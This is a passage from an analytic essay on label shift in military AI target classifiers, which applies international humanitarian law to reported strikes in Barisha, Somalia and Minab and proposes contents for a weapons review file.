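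Supporters of a variable threshold can argue that waiting for 90% certainty about the launcher may lead to more deaths than it prevents. But their threshold has no lower limit. If letting the launcher fire were nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, the rule would allow an attack at any probability above 10%, even if almost nine in ten such objects were not launchers. This is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. One compromise is to let the required certainty vary above a fixed minimum, although people would still disagree about the minimum.

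Valuable targets also tend to be rare, as the Scud launchers of 1991 were, which makes alarms for them more likely to be wrong.

Both positions depend on having the right probability. An object with an original score of 0.90 appears to meet a 90% threshold, but its corrected score in the example field mix is 0.19, far below both the 75% for the launcher and the 92% for the truck.

### Whether a known change of mix requires a new check

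Suppose a force has tested the example classifier on equal numbers of each class, and its intelligence staff know that combat vehicles are 2% of objects on the road it will watch. Article 57 seems to require the force at least to redo its calculation with the 2% figure. This takes minutes and delays nothing, so it would be hard to call infeasible under Wolf's test. Wolf also quotes a committee of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, saying that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. That information reasonably includes known base rates.

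Identifying the objects behind a random sample of alarms takes more effort, and a commander under attack could plausibly say that it isn't feasible that day. A commander could also argue that the base rate is irrelevant if analysts verify every object separately. That argument would be convincing only if the analysts had independent evidence and their error rate on the objects the classifier flags was known.

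It is less clear whether Article 36 requires a new review. Using a classifier on another road does not make it a new weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review weapons again after modifying them, which would cover a retrained network but perhaps not a change in the mix of objects it is used on. But reviewers always assume certain circumstances of use. If they approved a system because 1.4% of its alarms were for civilian vehicles, their approval can hardly extend to a place where 36.5% are.

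For US weapons within its scope, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a system derived from an approved one if changes to its algorithms, intended environment, target set or expected countermeasures make its risks fundamentally different. The provision does not mention class proportions, so officials would have to decide whether a 26-fold rise in the civilian share of alarms makes the risks fundamentally different.

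A practical solution is to approve a range of mixes in advance. Staff would only need to recalculate the expected alarms when the mix changed within that range. If it moved outside the range, the approval would be suspended until reviewers had examined the system again.

### Barisha and the strikes in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people, vehicles and other objects in video and images. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

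A survivor, Barakat, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about the people in it. Shabibi mentions no label or score, so it is unclear whether Maven also classified the vehicle as hostile. The location may also have influenced the decision, because a vehicle about 300 metres from such a raid can seem much more suspicious than the same vehicle on an ordinary road. An observer may adjust for location in this way without recording it.

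The investigation also compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and Bot Mutiny gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

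The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by six or seven percentage points, but with so few strikes the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

US operations also changed in other ways. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that strikes would not harm noncombatants. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The new rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even less clear. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes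 used AI, and the investigation itself concludes that AI's role is close to impossible to establish.

According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show an overall accuracy of about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Machine accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. New terrain and bad weather change how objects look in images, so these drops suggest a change in appearance more than a change in the proportions of object types. None of the figures gives the rate of alarms on civilian objects.

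### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Reports of the death toll range from 150 to 175. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates this finding by naming only AI.

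By March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault for the school strike in Iran, according to an official cited by Michigan Public (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. Members of Congress demanded their release that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

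Intelligence records had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from a Chinese summary of the US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The summary also says some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to flag outdated data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

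CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the platform marked records as old but could not show that this site had become a school.

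AI's part in selecting the site is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and that investigators examined whether AI or other data tools caused the mistake.

Article 52(3) requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that objects such as schools are civilian. Staff who saw only the old record may have had no doubt, even though the military held information that should have raised it. A duty to verify would be little use if a force could meet it by keeping such information in a separate system.

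Errors of this kind were more likely to matter because there were so many targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Suppose staff had rechecked a random 300 of the 13,000 entries on a target list and found none out of date. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the list, or 130 sites, could still have been out of date.

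### Records that would show label shift

Nobody has shown that label shift caused the harm in Barisha, Somalia or Minab. The known failure in Minab is an outdated record, which a change in class proportions would not explain. Label shift is a change in class proportions across many objects, so a single strike could not demonstrate it.

Investigators would need to know which strikes used the classifier, which version they used, and what mix of classes its test data contained. They would also need the number of objects it processed at the time and place of each strike, the scores and labels it gave them, and reliable identifications for a random sample of them. If label shift were the cause, the classifier would flag each type of civilian vehicle at the same rate as in testing, but civilian vehicles would make up a larger share of its alarms. Higher alarm rates within each type would indicate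 that the vehicles' appearance had changed or that the test results were faulty. If the alarms matched the forecast for the actual mix, investigators should look at how people reviewed them and decided to attack.

### The case that such systems reduce harm

Wolf points out that AI systems do not inherently produce more false positives than other methods. They can also be adjusted, for example to ignore weak alarms, which spares more civilian vehicles but misses more combat vehicles.

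Software could also catch human mistakes. After the Minab strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program that compared old records with recent satellite images might have detected the football pitch. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

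The public evidence for such a benefit is weak so far. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia, and the 2024 accuracy figures were higher for human analysts. Central Command's new checks could be the best test of the idea, if the command publishes how many outdated records the checks find and how many they miss.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm if the number of attacks rises. Suppose a system cuts the share of strikes that hit civilian objects from 10% to 5%, while the number of strikes grows from 100 to 300. The number of civilian objects hit then rises from 10 to 15. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor quotes, says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not compensate for the speed of these systems, according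 to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Supporters could reply that the additional strikes achieve military aims that would otherwise require more destructive methods. To test this, evaluators would have to compare the civilian harm from different ways of achieving the same aim, which is much harder than comparing error rates.

### What a review file should hold

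A review file should let someone who did not build the system check where it may operate and when it must stop. The table gives entries for the example classifier, assuming reviewers have approved it for one road and one sensor. The counts are per 10,000 objects.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Test mix | One third each of combat vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, with the number tested of every vehicle type |
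| Permitted field mixes | 1–5% combat vehicles, 3% decoys, the rest civilian vehicles |
| Expected alarms on civilian vehicles | 184–192, or 23–44% of all alarms |
| Expected after human review | 37–38, or 7–18% of confirmed alarms |
| Stopping condition | The estimated mix leaves the permitted range, or at least 55 of 100 randomly chosen alarms are on civilian vehicles |

The ranges cover only the permitted mixes. The file should also give the sampling error in the confusion matrix and separate alarm rates for types such as cars and trucks. The row for human review uses the rate from the earlier example, in which reviewers confirm 20% of alarms on civilian vehicles. Testers need to have measured that rate on the classifier's own false alarms.

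The limit of 55 allows for chance variation. At the least favourable permitted mix, where 44% of alarms are on civilian vehicles, only about 2% of audits would reach it. In the farming district at harvest time, where the share was 70%, almost every audit would. But if the share rose only to 50%, fewer than one audit in five would reach the limit, so reviewers would need larger samples to detect smaller changes.

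These stopping conditions detect departures from the forecast, but the forecast error rate may already be unacceptable. If up to 18% of confirmed alarms are on civilian vehicles, the system may still be useful for deciding where to send another sensor, but that rate would be very hard to defend if a confirmed alarm led directly to an attack. The file should therefore state what operators may do with a confirmed alarm, who can suspend the system, and who must approve its return to use.
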